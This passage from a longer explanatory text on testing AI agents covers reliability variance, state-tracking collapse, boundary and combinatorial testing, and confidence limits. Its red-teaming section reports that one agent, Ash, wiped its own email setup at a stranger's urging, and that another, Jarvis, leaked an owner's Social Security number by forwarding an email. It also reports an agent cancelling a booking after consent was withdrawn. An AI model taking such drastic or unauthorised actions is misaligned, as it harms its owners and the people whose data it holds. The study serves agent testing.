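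Lee also concludes that leaving the usual path *causes* runs to fail, but the reverse is also possible. An agent that has mistyped a file name may try unusual tools because it can't find the file, and that too would produce a gap that appears late. Lee estimates that restarting the least adherent third of runs at the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. If that gain held up in practice, restarting would be worthwhile whichever way the causation runs, but the estimate is calculated from recorded runs, not measured in a trial.

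All of this variation occurred without any change in the request, so the study shows how much an agent's behaviour on a long task can vary by chance. It is only a guess that a slightly different wording would cause the same kind of drift.

### More than the agent can track

An agent also has to keep track of the current state of its task. In the airline conversation, this includes which bookings the customer has, which the agent has already changed and what she has agreed to. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, tested whether agents lose track gradually or suddenly as the amount they must track grows.

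The main task was a puzzle in which the agent moves objects between rooms and containers in a certain order. Each puzzle had 5, 10, 20 or 40 things to track and 1, 2, 4 or 6 conditions linking each step to the current state of the puzzle. The agent, running Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature zero, attempted 100 puzzles for each of the 16 combinations, with a limit of 40 steps. It solved every puzzle with 5 things to track. With 10, its success rate depended on the number of conditions, and with 20 or 40 it solved none.

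The agent's reliability per item must have worsened as the load grew, because a small, constant risk of error would not explain this result. If the agent solves 100 puzzles out of 100, its true success rate is very probably at least 97%. If each item carried a fixed chance of error, a puzzle with 20 items would be like four puzzles with 5 items in a row, and the agent should solve at least 89% of them (0.97 to the fourth power). If errors instead came from confusing one item with another, the agent should still solve at least 56%, since there are 19 times as many pairs among 20 items as among 5, but it solved none. The step limit may have contributed, since Song and Cai also found that the length of the task affected success.

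Song and Cai count a drop between neighbouring combinations as a cliff only if it exceeds 30 percentage points. This rule sensibly guards against false positives, but neighbours in the main grid are far apart because the number of items doubles at each step. A fall from 100% to zero between 5 and 20 items could be a sudden collapse at 12 or a steady decline over the whole range. Song and Cai ran finer scans to locate the edge for each model. They had chosen the puzzle as their main task partly because two models dropped by at least 20 points between neighbouring levels in a pilot, so finding a cliff there doesn't show that most tasks have one. Two other tasks, navigating rooms and chaining tools, showed the same broad pattern of success at low loads and failure at high ones. Both GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a limit, though GPT-4o mini reached it later.

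Song and Cai also checked whether the agent lost track of the puzzle before it took an invalid action. The agent kept a written record of the puzzle's state, which they compared with the true state after every step. They counted the record as lost once its average agreement with the true state over the last few steps fell below half. Among the 82 failed runs near the edge in which they could date both events, the record was lost before the first invalid action in 78% and on the same step in 22%. The loss usually came two steps before the invalid action. The figures were similar for the other tasks and the second model.

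This result is encouraging for a tester because she can count the load. She can give the airline agent a customer with 3 bookings, then 6, then 12, while keeping the request the same. If the developer's traces include the agent's notes, she can also check those and may catch the problem before the agent acts on it. But Song and Cai's puzzles are artificial, and a real airline agent can look up a booking again, so its limit may be much higher or may not matter in practice.

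### Mistakes that the agent does not notice

A small change in what an agent reads would do less harm if the agent noticed something odd and asked about it. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines how often agents fail to do this. It uses 25 tasks from Toolathlon and 25 from APEX-Agents, which covers work in banking, consulting and corporate law. Each altered version of a task changes one of four things: the user's message, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier, or the description of the tools. The change removes something necessary, adds something irrelevant or inserts something false. This gives 12 altered versions of each task, so each of the ten models ran 300 per benchmark.

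Every model did worse on both benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, but the averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, altered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score of all ten models on the original tasks but lost almost half of it. A tester who saw only the original scores would have picked this model, which was the most fragile of the three.

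The size of a change did not reliably predict how much it lowered success. In a closer study of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered success about four times as much as adding or removing a whole tool. Xu and colleagues explain that a call to a tool with a false description still runs without an error, so the agent gets no sign that it has misunderstood what the tool does.

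Xu and colleagues then read 30 traces in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had succeeded on the original task and failed on the altered one. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. This fits the idea that small changes have large effects because nothing corrects them during the run. But if the agent had spotted a problem and recovered, the run would have counted as a success and been left out of the 30, so the count doesn't measure how often the agent notices altered information in general. The traces also come from only 13 tasks and a single model, which the researchers chose for its large losses.

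Chance probably also accounts for some of the 30 failures, because the agent attempted each altered task only once. Twenty of the failures were on Toolathlon, where, in Lee's data, a model that had succeeded on a task failed about 32% of the time when it tried the same task again unchanged. That rate is derived from the numbers of mixed and consistent results.

### The classical case for testing at boundaries

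The claim that failures gather at boundaries comes from ordinary software, and none of these mechanisms implies it. White and Cohen gave the claim its classical form in 1980, in *A Domain Strategy for Computer Program Testing*. They call a behaviour region a domain and distinguish two kinds of error. In a computation error, the program puts the input in the right domain but calculates the wrong result. In a domain error, a border is in the wrong place, which produces a failure region like the refund agent's from $101 to $141.

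Suppose the shop decides that postage counts towards the $100 limit, so that the agent should approve a refund when price plus postage is at most $100. On a chart with the price along the bottom and the postage up the side, this border is a sloping straight line. White and Cohen's method needs two tests on the line and one just outside it, between the other two:

| Price | Postage | Total | Correct action |
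|---|---|---|---|
| $95 | $5 | $100 | approve |
| $60 | $40 | $100 | approve |
| $80 | $21 | $101 | refuse |

If the agent's limit is really $90, it wrongly refuses the first two. If it counts only the price and not the postage, it handles the first two correctly but wrongly approves the third. Three tests are enough to catch almost any shift or tilt of the border, provided the border is straight and the program applies it consistently. White and Cohen took the borders from the program's own code, so they had no border to test for a condition the programmer had forgotten. A tester with the shop's policy can take the border from that instead. But she can't assume that an agent applies one consistent border, because it may treat the same total differently when the customer is rude or misspells a word.

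Boundary tests can be useful even when most failures are not near the boundary. Under the simpler policy without postage, the agent that approves everything up to $141 gets the 41 amounts from $101 to $141 wrong. Only the first is next to the required boundary, and only the last is next to the observed one. If a tester picked whole-dollar amounts at random from $1 to $200, each test would have about a one in five chance of revealing this fault. If the agent's limit were $102, the chance would be one in a hundred. A test at $101 would reveal either fault, as long as the agent behaves the same way every time. Boundary testing is good at catching small shifts in the limit that random testing would probably miss, but it has no such advantage when the failure is unrelated to the limit.

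### Blocks, strips and points

Whether other tests would find a failure depends on the shape of the failure region. In 1996 Chan, Chen and colleagues described three shapes such regions tend to take in ordinary programs. A chart for the refund agent can illustrate them, with amounts from $1 to $200 along the bottom and days since purchase, from 0 to 60, up the side. Every request the agent handles wrongly is a black dot.

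In a **block** pattern, the dots form a solid patch. The agent might mishandle refunds of $20 to $60 for purchases made 25 to 35 days ago, perhaps because it confuses two versions of the returns rule. A test anywhere in the patch finds the problem, but a test at the $100 limit doesn't.

A **strip** is a long, narrow band. If the agent approves up to $141, the band runs the full height of the chart between $101 and $141. If it has the wrong rule for postage, the band would slope on a chart of price against postage. White and Cohen's argument predicts this pattern, and boundary tests are well suited to it.

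In a **point** pattern, failures are scattered, with correct behaviour all around them. The agent might fail at $77 on day 3 and $148 on day 51 because those customers wrote the amount in an unusual way. Passing tests nearby are therefore no evidence that a given case will pass, and finding one failure doesn't help locate the next.

The pattern of failures also depends on which variables the tester charts. If every request written in capital letters fails, the failures look like scattered points on a chart of amounts and days, but form a solid block on a chart that includes writing style. This makes it hard to say which pattern agents follow. The drops that Rabanser and colleagues found after rewording would mostly look like scattered points to a tester who recorded only the facts of each request. In Song and Cai's puzzle, by contrast, the agent failed at every combination with 20 or 40 things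 to track, which is half the grid, so its failures form a large block that starts at a boundary and extends far beyond it. Failure was most certain well away from the boundary. Researchers have also drawn failure maps for chat models, but those models reply in text and don't act under a policy.

### Boundary tests and ordinary tests compared

Lin and colleagues ran two kinds of test on agents using AgentEval, their program that learns an agent's workflow by talking to it and then writes its own tests. Functional tests repeat a workflow that the agent has already completed successfully. Boundary tests change one of the customer's messages at a point where the agent should check something, such as the customer's consent. They ran both kinds on four agents (for an airline, a shop, a telephone company and a bank), all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and repeated the whole procedure five times.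 Manual checking confirmed 43 faulty runs from each kind of test.

Equal counts would mean little if AgentEval had run many more tests of one kind than the other. It could write at most 50 tests of each kind per agent and repetition, or 1,000 of each kind in all. About 945 of the boundary tests were valid, meaning that they described a real boundary and had a result one could judge from the conversation. Lin and colleagues give no total for the functional tests, and AgentEval stops writing these early if it runs out of new ones. Applying the functional tests' validity rates to the limit of 1,000 gives at most about 900 valid tests.

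| Kind of test | Valid tests | Confirmed faulty runs | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | about 945 | 43 | about 4.6% |
| Functional | at most about 900 | 43 | at least about 4.8% |

The boundary tests therefore found faults no more often than the ordinary ones. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of the boundary yield to the ordinary yield would be about 0.6 to 1.4, so boundary tests might be up to 1.4 times as productive but probably not twice. The real uncertainty is greater because the table counts faulty runs rather than separate faults, and a single fault can produce a faulty run in each of the five repetitions.

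The comparison doesn't rule out that failures gather at boundaries, because both sets of tests touch boundaries, one more deliberately than the other. In one functional test, a customer asks to cancel an airline booking, which the agent should refuse, and then asks about another, which the agent should offer to cancel because it is in business class. This tests both sides of the rule on cabin class, although it counts as an ordinary workflow. Functional tests also caught agents skipping required checks.

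Lin and colleagues also generated boundary tests in three simpler ways, which helps to show whether aiming at more boundaries finds more faults:

| How AgentEval chose where to make the change | Different boundaries covered per agent | Confirmed faulty runs |
|---|---|---|
| at each point in a map of the workflow | 42 | 43 |
| at random turns in earlier conversations | 32 | 39 |
| wherever a language model suggested after reading those conversations | 37 | 32 |
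| the same, with a summary of the map | 38 | 21 |

The boundary figures are averages over the four agents, and the faulty runs are totals over all agents and repetitions. Changing random turns covered the fewest boundaries but found almost as many faults as the full method. Giving the language model a summary of the map covered more boundaries than changing random turns but found about half as many faults. The number of boundaries a set of tests covers evidently doesn't reliably predict how many faults it will find. But between 91% and 98% of the random-turn tests, depending on the agent, still met the definition of a valid boundary test, so they aren't a sample of requests far from any boundary.

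Lin and colleagues also use "boundary" in a different sense, to mean a point in the conversation where a correct agent has to check something. The agent's behaviour may or may not change abruptly between similar requests at that point, and they did not look for the exact request at which it changes. Their results therefore don't show whether failures are more common near an abrupt change like the one between $141 and $142.

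The refund tester could measure this for her own agent by drawing requests at random from the shop's real traffic and running each in a fresh session. She would then sort them by distance from the nearest known boundary and compare the failure rates of the near and far groups. If 4.5% of the far requests fail, she needs nearly 500 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rate twice as high in the near group. If she can't do that many runs, she could reasonably test just inside and just outside each limit in the policy, where a few runs can reveal even a small shift, and use most of the remaining runs for ordinary requests with varied wording and different amounts of information for the agent to keep track of.

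## What hand-written tests can and cannot find

A hand-written test works well for checking a rule the tester already knows. To test the refund agent's $100 limit, she writes a request for $101 and records "refuse" as the correct action. The agent wrongly approves about 90% of such requests, so one run has about a 90% chance of exposing the fault, and two runs about 99%.

Chosen tests also suit rare but serious cases. Suppose one request in 10,000 could lead the agent to close the wrong customer's account. A random sample of 50 real requests would include such a request about 0.5% of the time, but a tester who has thought of the danger can write one in a few minutes. She also has to decide what the agent should do, which may take experience. Someone who has handled refunds for years is more likely to notice a question that the policy leaves open, such as whether a refund includes postage.

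Hand-written tests can only cover what their author thinks of. In a talk that AI Engineer transcribed, Leonard Tang describes testing a bank's loan assistant that had an eighteen-line code of conduct. He reports that his company's automated search found cases that the code did not cover. He gives no figures, but the result is plausible, because people who write tests from a list of rules tend to vary what the rules mention.

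### Failures that need several conditions at once

A tester can also think of every relevant condition and still miss the combinations that make the agent fail. Suppose she lists ten yes/no facts about a refund request, such as whether the customer paid with a gift card, whether the item was on sale and whether it was a present. These make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If the agent fails only when five particular facts are all true, the other five can take any values, so it fails on 2⁵ = 32 combinations, or one in 32.

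A natural plan is to start with an ordinary request, where all ten answers are "no", and change one answer at a time. This takes eleven tests, none with more than one "yes". The failure needs five, so all eleven tests pass, and they would still pass if she ran each a thousand times. She has learned that no condition causes a failure on its own, but she could easily conclude, wrongly, that the conditions are harmless.

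She could instead set all ten answers by tossing a coin. Each test then has a 31 in 32 chance of missing the failure region, and the chance that 50 tests all miss it is (31/32)⁵⁰, or about 20%. If the agent fails in only 30% of runs inside the region, the odds are worse, because a test has to land in the region and then also produce a failure:

P(no failure in n tests) = (1 − pq)ⁿ

If p is the share of requests in the failure region and q is the agent's failure rate inside it, the chance that n independent, randomly drawn tests reveal no failure is (1 − pq)^n. With p = 1/32, q = 0.3 and n = 50, that chance is about 62%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at the same p, a tester would need 95 tests if the agent always fails in the region, and 319 if it fails there 30% of the time.

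With a budget of 50 runs, a tester is more likely to find a failure by running 50 different requests once each than by running ten requests five times each. The chance of seeing no failure is 62% with the first plan and 77% with the second. Repeated runs are useful for measuring how often a suspect request fails, but they are an inefficient way to find such requests.

Combinatorial testing is more systematic. The tester uses a covering array, a set of tests that includes every combination of settings for any two conditions, or for any three or more if she can run enough tests. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* shows that 13 tests are enough to cover every combination of settings for any three of ten yes/no conditions. For each of the three plans, the table gives the chance that a set of tests includes a combination that can trigger the failure, assuming every combination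 of settings for the conditions involved is equally likely to be the harmful one.

| Conditions that must combine | 11 tests, one change each | 13 tests covering every three | 50 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 31% | at most 81% | 96% |
| 5 | 19% | at most 41% | 80% |

The figures for the eleven tests are probably too generous, because failures are more likely to involve unusual circumstances than the ordinary ones in her starting request.

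*Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* recommends measuring the share of combinations that a set of tests leaves out, since nobody has shown that the software works correctly there. A tester can usefully check a hand-written collection this way without running the agent, but the measure only counts combinations of the conditions on her list. If the agent mishandles customers who mention an earlier refund, and every test leaves that out, neither a covering array nor coin tosses will find the problem. A long list is therefore worth having, and it requires fewer extra tests than one might expect. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the size of a covering array is proportional to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of conditions, v is the number of values each can take and t is the number that must combine. The number of tests therefore grows slowly as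 conditions are added, but quickly as the combinations to be covered get larger.

### How many conditions a failure usually needs

In ordinary software, failures that need five conditions to hold at once appear to be rare. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed how many conditions each failure needed in 329 error reports from a NASA data system, and compared the results with earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, 97% of the flaws needed no more than two conditions, and the most complicated needed four. In an early web browser and web server, more than 70% of failures needed one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule and concludes that testing all combinations of four to six factors can give very strong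 assurance, though no guarantee.

The results vary between systems. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that covering all pairs of values would identify 50% to 97% of faults, depending on the study. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo discuss a distant relative of today's agents, a program that planned the operations of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. Covering all pairs found over 80% of the bugs that made its plans incorrect or kept it from reaching a plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) looked at software that controls trains and found signs that faults there may involve more inputs than the earlier studies suggested, so covering every combination of four values might not be enough.

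There are two reasons to be careful about applying the rule to agents. Error reports contain only failures that somebody has triggered, and a failure that needs seven conditions is less likely to have happened to anyone. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also warn that combinatorial testing may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, as agents do.

If the refund tester accepts the rule anyway, she could test every combination of settings for any five conditions. This takes at least 32 tests, and a rule of thumb from Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo suggests that it could take two or three times as many (64 to 96). At least one of these tests is certain to land in the failure region. But if the agent fails there in only 30% of runs, a single run will probably miss the failure, so she would still have to run the whole set several times.

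### Combinations in models that answer questions about pictures

*TestifAI* (2026) reports that researchers have applied combinatorial testing to deep-learning systems, which include language models, but have concentrated on covering combinations rather than predicting their effects on the system. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence about those effects, though for models that answer questions about photographs rather than for agents.

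Researchers started with 1,500 questions about photographs. They degraded each photograph in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 20 versions of each photograph and 20 of each question, which could be paired in 400 ways. They then kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in the original form and with each of the 40 alterations alone. For the two Qwen models they tested, 26% and 29% of these questions failed on at least one of the 400 pairings, although only about 0.4% and 0.5% of the individual runs failed. An affected question failed on about seven pairings on average. An engineer who looked only at the average would see over 99% accuracy and might not realise that more than a quarter of the questions failed on at least one pairing.

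In one example, a Qwen model correctly answered "black" when the photograph was slightly blurred, and also when the question contained the kind of misread characters a scanner produces. With both changes together, it answered "brown". The model answered this question correctly in all 40 tests with a single change and in all 25 pairings with both changes at full strength, but failed on four of the 400 pairings. A tester who tried 25 of the 400 at random would have had a 23% chance of finding at least one of those four failures, and would have needed to try 211 for a 95% chance.

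Most of these failures were not due to chance. When Wan and Wang repeated the failed runs, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable passing runs turned into failures. Grading errors may have made the problem look somewhat larger, since they reviewed 71 failures and found full support for only 57. The Qwen models are also small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and have no tools or policy. No equivalent measurement seems to exist for agents. Xu and colleagues, for example, altered the agent's instructions, tools and context one at a time and left combinations to future work.

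The results partly support the common instinct to test the worst cases. With 25 tests per question, starting with the strongest changes found 65% to 68% of the affected questions for the Qwen models. Covering arrays for pairs found 53% to 57%, and random choice found about 43%. But a question that had passed all 25 pairings at full strength had an 11% to 14% chance of failing on a milder one. Stronger typing errors can fall on different letters from weaker ones, so passing the severe version doesn't imply passing the mild one. Wan and Wang got the best results by starting with the pairings that had most often made other models fail, which found about 80% of the affected questions in 25 tests.

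### What fifty passes can prove

Suppose the refund agent passes all 50 of the tester's tests. She would like to tell the shop how often it might still fail. If she drew the requests at random and independently from the shop's real traffic, she can work out a limit. Let p be the true failure rate. The chance that one test passes is 1 − p, and the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get the upper limit at 95% confidence, she finds the failure rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

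(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 50 this is 5.8%. If the true rate were any higher, she would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. A simple approximation, 3/n, gives 6%.

| Random tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

An agent can therefore pass 50 test runs and still fail often. If it fails one customer in 20, it would pass all 50 runs about 8% of the time. In a shop that gets 1,000 refund requests a day, that agent would make about 50 mistakes a day.

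Tests that she chose herself don't justify even this limit, because the calculation holds only if every kind of request is as likely to turn up in the tests as in real traffic. Suppose a tenth of customers type in a hurry, and the agent gets all of their requests wrong. Fifty random requests would almost certainly reveal this, because the chance of all of them passing is only 0.5%. But if she writes 50 requests in careful sentences, all of them will pass, and so would 5,000 more like them. If she instead picked unusually difficult requests and the agent passed them all, its real failure rate may be well below 5.8%, but she can't tell how far below.

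A random sample loses its value if the developer keeps using it. Suppose the agent fails three of the 50 tests, and the developer edits the prompt until all of them pass. The new agent passes because the developer adjusted it to those 50 requests, so estimating its failure rate requires a fresh sample. The limit on the failure rate also does not apply to an adaptive search, which chooses each request based on earlier results. AI Engineer cautions that a search that finds no failures is a limited result and does not prove the product correct, though Tang regards it as a sign that the product is ready for release.

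The choice between sampling real traffic and tossing coins also matters. If each of the five harmful conditions from the earlier example applies to 10% of real requests, independently of the others, all five occur together in one request in 100,000. Fifty requests made by tossing coins have an 80% chance of including that combination, while 50 real requests have a 0.05% chance. Coin tosses are therefore much better for finding the fault, but the shop needs a sample of real requests to estimate how many customers it affects.

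### Solutions that passed every test

Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, measured how much a set of passed tests can miss. They asked the model Gemini 3 Flash Preview to write regular expressions, short patterns that describe a set of texts. A website might use one to check whether an email address has the right form. Each of the 30 tasks had a description in English and a reference pattern that the model did not see. A program generated 24 checks for each task, half with texts that the pattern should accept and half with texts it should reject. When a pattern failed, the model saw up to four of the failed checks and tried again.

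Only five of the 30 patterns passed every check on the first attempt, but all 30 passed within six attempts. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy then used a second program to search for texts on which each pattern disagreed with the reference. It tried up to 320 texts per round, concentrating on those close to the likely boundaries, such as slightly altered versions of the earlier examples. After the model had up to two chances to repair any errors, 7 of the 30 patterns (23%) still disagreed with the reference on some text.

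One task asked for seven or more letters. The model's pattern accepted any text containing seven letters in a row, such as "12abcdefg!". The repaired version accepted only texts made up entirely of letters. In many of the other errors, the pattern was also roughly right but too permissive in edge cases that none of the 24 checks covered.

The 23% figure understates how many patterns had hidden errors when they first passed, because it was measured after the repairs. The search added 80 counterexamples, at most eight per task, so at least ten of the 30 patterns must have failed it at least once. However, some of the disagreements may not be model errors. For a task that began "contains 'dog'", one repair changed a pattern that accepted "hotdog" into one that rejected it, which may match the reference but is a strange reading of "contains".

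With only 30 tasks, the 95% interval for the 23% runs from 12% to 41%, and a different model or kind of task could give a different figure. The program generated the checks, so the study doesn't measure how well a person would have chosen them. An expert might well have tried seven letters with a digit in front. The model had also seen some of the checks while correcting its patterns, so passing them was weaker evidence. This is realistic, though, since developers often correct an agent until it passes a fixed set of tests.

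### Twenty researchers without a script

Manual testers can also work without a list, talking to an agent freely and pursuing anything odd they notice. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six agents that ran around the clock, with their own email accounts, a chat server and the ability to run commands on a computer. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave, and the paper describes eleven cases in which they succeeded.

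In one case, a researcher gave an agent called Ash a made-up password to keep secret from its owner, then asked it to delete the email that mentioned the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After some persuasion, it asked her to confirm, then wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner could not use the account until he reinstalled it, and the email was still on the provider's server. Someone writing tests in advance would probably not have thought of this one, because the failure depended on a missing tool, a persistent stranger and a drastic solution that the agent proposed itself.

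An agent called Jarvis managed a mailbox containing its fictional owner's Social Security number. Jarvis refused when someone other than the owner asked for the number directly, but when asked to forward the whole email, it sent everything, including the number and the owner's bank details. A tester who had tried only the direct request would have recorded a pass. Both requests would reveal the number, but their wording differs a good deal, so this isn't evidence of a discontinuous boundary.

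Open-ended testing by hand can therefore find failures that would be very difficult to anticipate. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious weaknesses exist, which takes only one example, rather than estimate how often they occur. They also describe five unsuccessful attempts to cause a failure, including one in which an agent refused to help fake the sender of an email. But the agents' failure rate can't be calculated from the eleven successful attempts and five unsuccessful ones, because the researchers selected the cases to report and did not count all their attempts.

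The cases are also hard to repeat. The agents could edit their own instructions and memory, so by the end of the study a researcher might have been talking to a rather different agent from the one at the start. The team also updated the software that ran the agents partway through, on 10 February. Shapira and colleagues published the logs, so others can check what happened, but rerunning a conversation would not recreate the agent's state at the time.

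We also cannot say which parts of the input space the researchers covered. They were volunteers who chose what to try, so if a type of failure doesn't appear in the paper, the agents may not have it, or the researchers may not have looked for it. The setup was also unusually permissive. It went against the software's security advice not to let untrusted people message an agent directly, so a shop's refund agent with a few restricted tools would probably not fail in the same ways.

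A tester can make up for some of this by turning each surprise into a repeatable test. For Jarvis, she would restore the same mailbox and instructions before every run, ask for the number directly in 20 sessions and for the whole email in another 20, and count how often the number appears in the reply. She would then have a rate for each request and a test she could run again after the next update, but she still would not know what else the twenty researchers had missed.

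## Discovering an agent's hidden conditions through conversation

An agent may not apply some of its conditions until several turns into a conversation. Suppose an outside auditor wants to know whether the airline's agent will cancel a booking before the customer has agreed to it. She has only the chat window, so she can't look up the rule about consent in the policy. Opening the conversation with "Yes" won't help, because there is nothing yet to agree to. She first has to choose a booking and explain why she wants to cancel it, and she can only learn that the agent requires this information by talking to it.

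Lin and colleagues built AgentEval to automate this kind of exploration. It turns a set of conversations into a map of the agent's workflow and writes tests for the points on that map. They later built AdaT², which instead collects the rules stated in the agent's replies.

### When the same message needs different responses

Two identical requests can lie on opposite sides of a boundary, as Lin and colleagues point out in their paper on AdaT². The correct response to the airline customer's "Yes" depends on what came just before it:

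| What the agent has just done | Correct response to "Yes" |
|---|---|
| named booking Z7GOZK and asked whether to cancel it | cancel it |
| listed three bookings and asked which one to cancel | ask again which one |
| refused because the booking does not qualify | refuse again |

A tester who measures only the distance between messages would put all three cases at distance zero. To apply the definition of a discontinuous boundary, she has to treat the whole conversation and the state of the database as the input. She could then measure distance by counting the turns on which two conversations differ. Two conversations that differ in only one customer message would be close together, even if that message came early.

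This makes the input space much larger. If a customer could send ten kinds of message at each turn, there would be 1,000 possible three-turn conversations and a million six-turn ones. Most would never reach the point where the agent asks for consent, so a tester needs a way to get there reliably.

### Exploring the airline agent

AgentEval starts by holding a series of conversations with the agent, each in a fresh session. One language model, the planner, sets a goal for the session, and another, the driver, plays the customer. The early sessions follow a fixed schedule in which the driver asks what the agent can do and what information it needs, then completes an ordinary task, then repeats an earlier request to see whether the agent handles it the same way. After that, the planner reads the conversations so far and chooses something they haven't covered well.

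In one session, the driver cancelled booking Z7GOZK. In another, it asked to cancel a booking that didn't qualify, and the agent refused and explained the policy. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which reprints a version of the airline's policy, includes the rule that the agent must first obtain the user ID, the reservation ID and the reason for cancelling. The conversation about Z7GOZK reveals only some of the policy's conditions:

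| Condition in the policy | Evidence in the conversation |
|---|---|
| The agent needs the customer's user ID | None, because the driver gave it without being asked |
| The agent needs to know which booking and why | The agent asks for both |
| The booking must qualify for cancellation | The agent reports that it is eligible, but not why |
| The customer must say yes | The agent asks whether to go ahead |
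| The agent can't cancel a partly flown trip | None |

The refusal in the other session reveals some of the missing eligibility rules. A tester would need more sessions, with different customers and bookings, to find the rest.

### Turning conversations into a map

The agent may ask for a "booking code" in one session and a "booking reference" in another. If AgentEval treated these as different events, its map would grow with every new phrasing. A language model therefore reads all the sessions and writes a shared list of labels. It gives each turn one label for what the customer did and one for what the agent did. The agent's question about Z7GOZK becomes `request_confirmation`, and its final message becomes `confirm_completion`.

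An ordinary algorithm then builds the map, which Lin and colleagues call a conversational workflow graph. Each kind of agent activity becomes a node. Whenever one activity directly follows another in a session, the algorithm draws an arrow between them, or adds one to the count if the arrow already exists. It also records what the customer did in between. If both cancellation sessions began with the agent listing the customer's bookings, they would produce three arrows:

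| From | To | What the customer did | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| lists bookings, asks which and why | requests confirmation | named Z7GOZK and gave a reason | 1 |
| requests confirmation | confirms completion | answered yes | 1 |
| lists bookings, asks which and why | refuses and explains the policy | named a booking that doesn't qualify | 1 |

One map of the whole airline agent had 46 activities and 54 arrows, an average of about 1.2 arrows into each activity. The mapping method comes from process mining, which reconstructs how an organisation works from records of past cases.

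An arrow in the map shows that one activity followed another, but not what had happened earlier in the session. Lin and colleagues note that such graphs can imply paths that nobody has observed from start to finish, because they join pieces of different sessions. The map could also hide a boundary if the language model gave the same label to a refusal over cabin class and a refusal over a partly flown trip, because one node would then stand for two conditions.

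### Following a route and changing one message

AgentEval uses the map to write boundary tests. At each node, a language model writes a test that follows a known route to that point and then changes one of the customer's actions. For the cancellation, Lin and colleagues ask whether the agent would still cancel if the customer said yes before the agent had requested confirmation. A test of this could run as follows:

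1. AgentEval starts a fresh session in which Z7GOZK is an active booking again.
2. A language model playing the customer, called the runner, gives the user ID and asks to see the bookings. The agent lists three and asks which one to cancel, and why.
3. The runner names Z7GOZK, says that its plans have changed, and adds "yes, go ahead" in the same message. This is the only change from the original route.
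4. A separate judge reads the conversation. The agent passes if it still asks for confirmation and fails if it reports that it has cancelled the booking. The verdict is inconclusive if, say, the agent can't find the customer's account and the conversation never gets that far.

This test follows the same opening as the original conversation, so if the agent behaves differently, the changed message is the likely cause. But the wording of the opening can also differ between runs. The agent may ask its questions in a different order, so the runner has to adapt its messages to the agent's replies. The tester therefore can't be sure that the changed message caused the difference until she has repeated both versions several times.

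AgentEval also has to guess which of the agent's habits are rules. The agent asked for confirmation before cancelling in every session AgentEval observed, so it can reasonably infer that confirmation is required, and the policy supports this. The inference is less clear in another test, where the runner gives the user ID of a customer with three reservations and asks to see "the details of my reservation". The agent passes if it asks which one she means or offers to look them up first, and fails if it shows details without establishing which one. An agent that showed her all three would apparently fail, though it is hard to see what harm that would do.

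Some failures are much more clear-cut. In one of the real faults in the AgentEval study, an agent cancelled a booking worth $8,872 after the customer had withdrawn her request. No single-message test could have found this fault, because the customer has to make the request before she can withdraw it. Asking for consent also isn't enough if the agent then loses track of whether the customer still consents.

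### How much the map helps

To find out how much the map contributes, Lin and colleagues used the same four agents as in their comparison of boundary and functional tests. All four come from τ³-bench, the current version of the airline's benchmark. The bank's agent is a different sort of challenge, because its rules are spread over 698 documents, as Sierra (2026), in *τ³-Bench*, explains.The table breaks down the number of different boundaries covered by agent, for the full method and the three simpler ones. The figures are averages over the five repetitions, each with at most 50 boundary tests per agent:

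| Agent | Conversations only | With a summary of the map | Random turns | A test at each node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 36.4 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 46.0 |
| Shop | 36.2 | 35.6 | 31.6 | 42.6 |
| Telephone company | 38.2 | 36.8 | 28.0 | 38.8 |
| Bank | 39.0 | 37.4 | 36.2 | 42.4 |

Writing a test at each node covered the most boundaries for every agent, but its advantage over giving a language model the conversations was uneven. It was 9.6 boundaries for the airline but only 0.6 for the telephone company. The smaller difference could easily be due to chance, because results for the telephone company typically varied by four to six boundaries between repetitions. The map-guided tests for that agent also repeated one another slightly more often than those from either of the other language-model methods. Across all four agents, the average advantage was 5.0 boundaries, with a 95% interval of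 about 2 to 8 if the repetitions were independent. The map therefore probably helps overall, but a tester couldn't rely on it to help with any particular agent.

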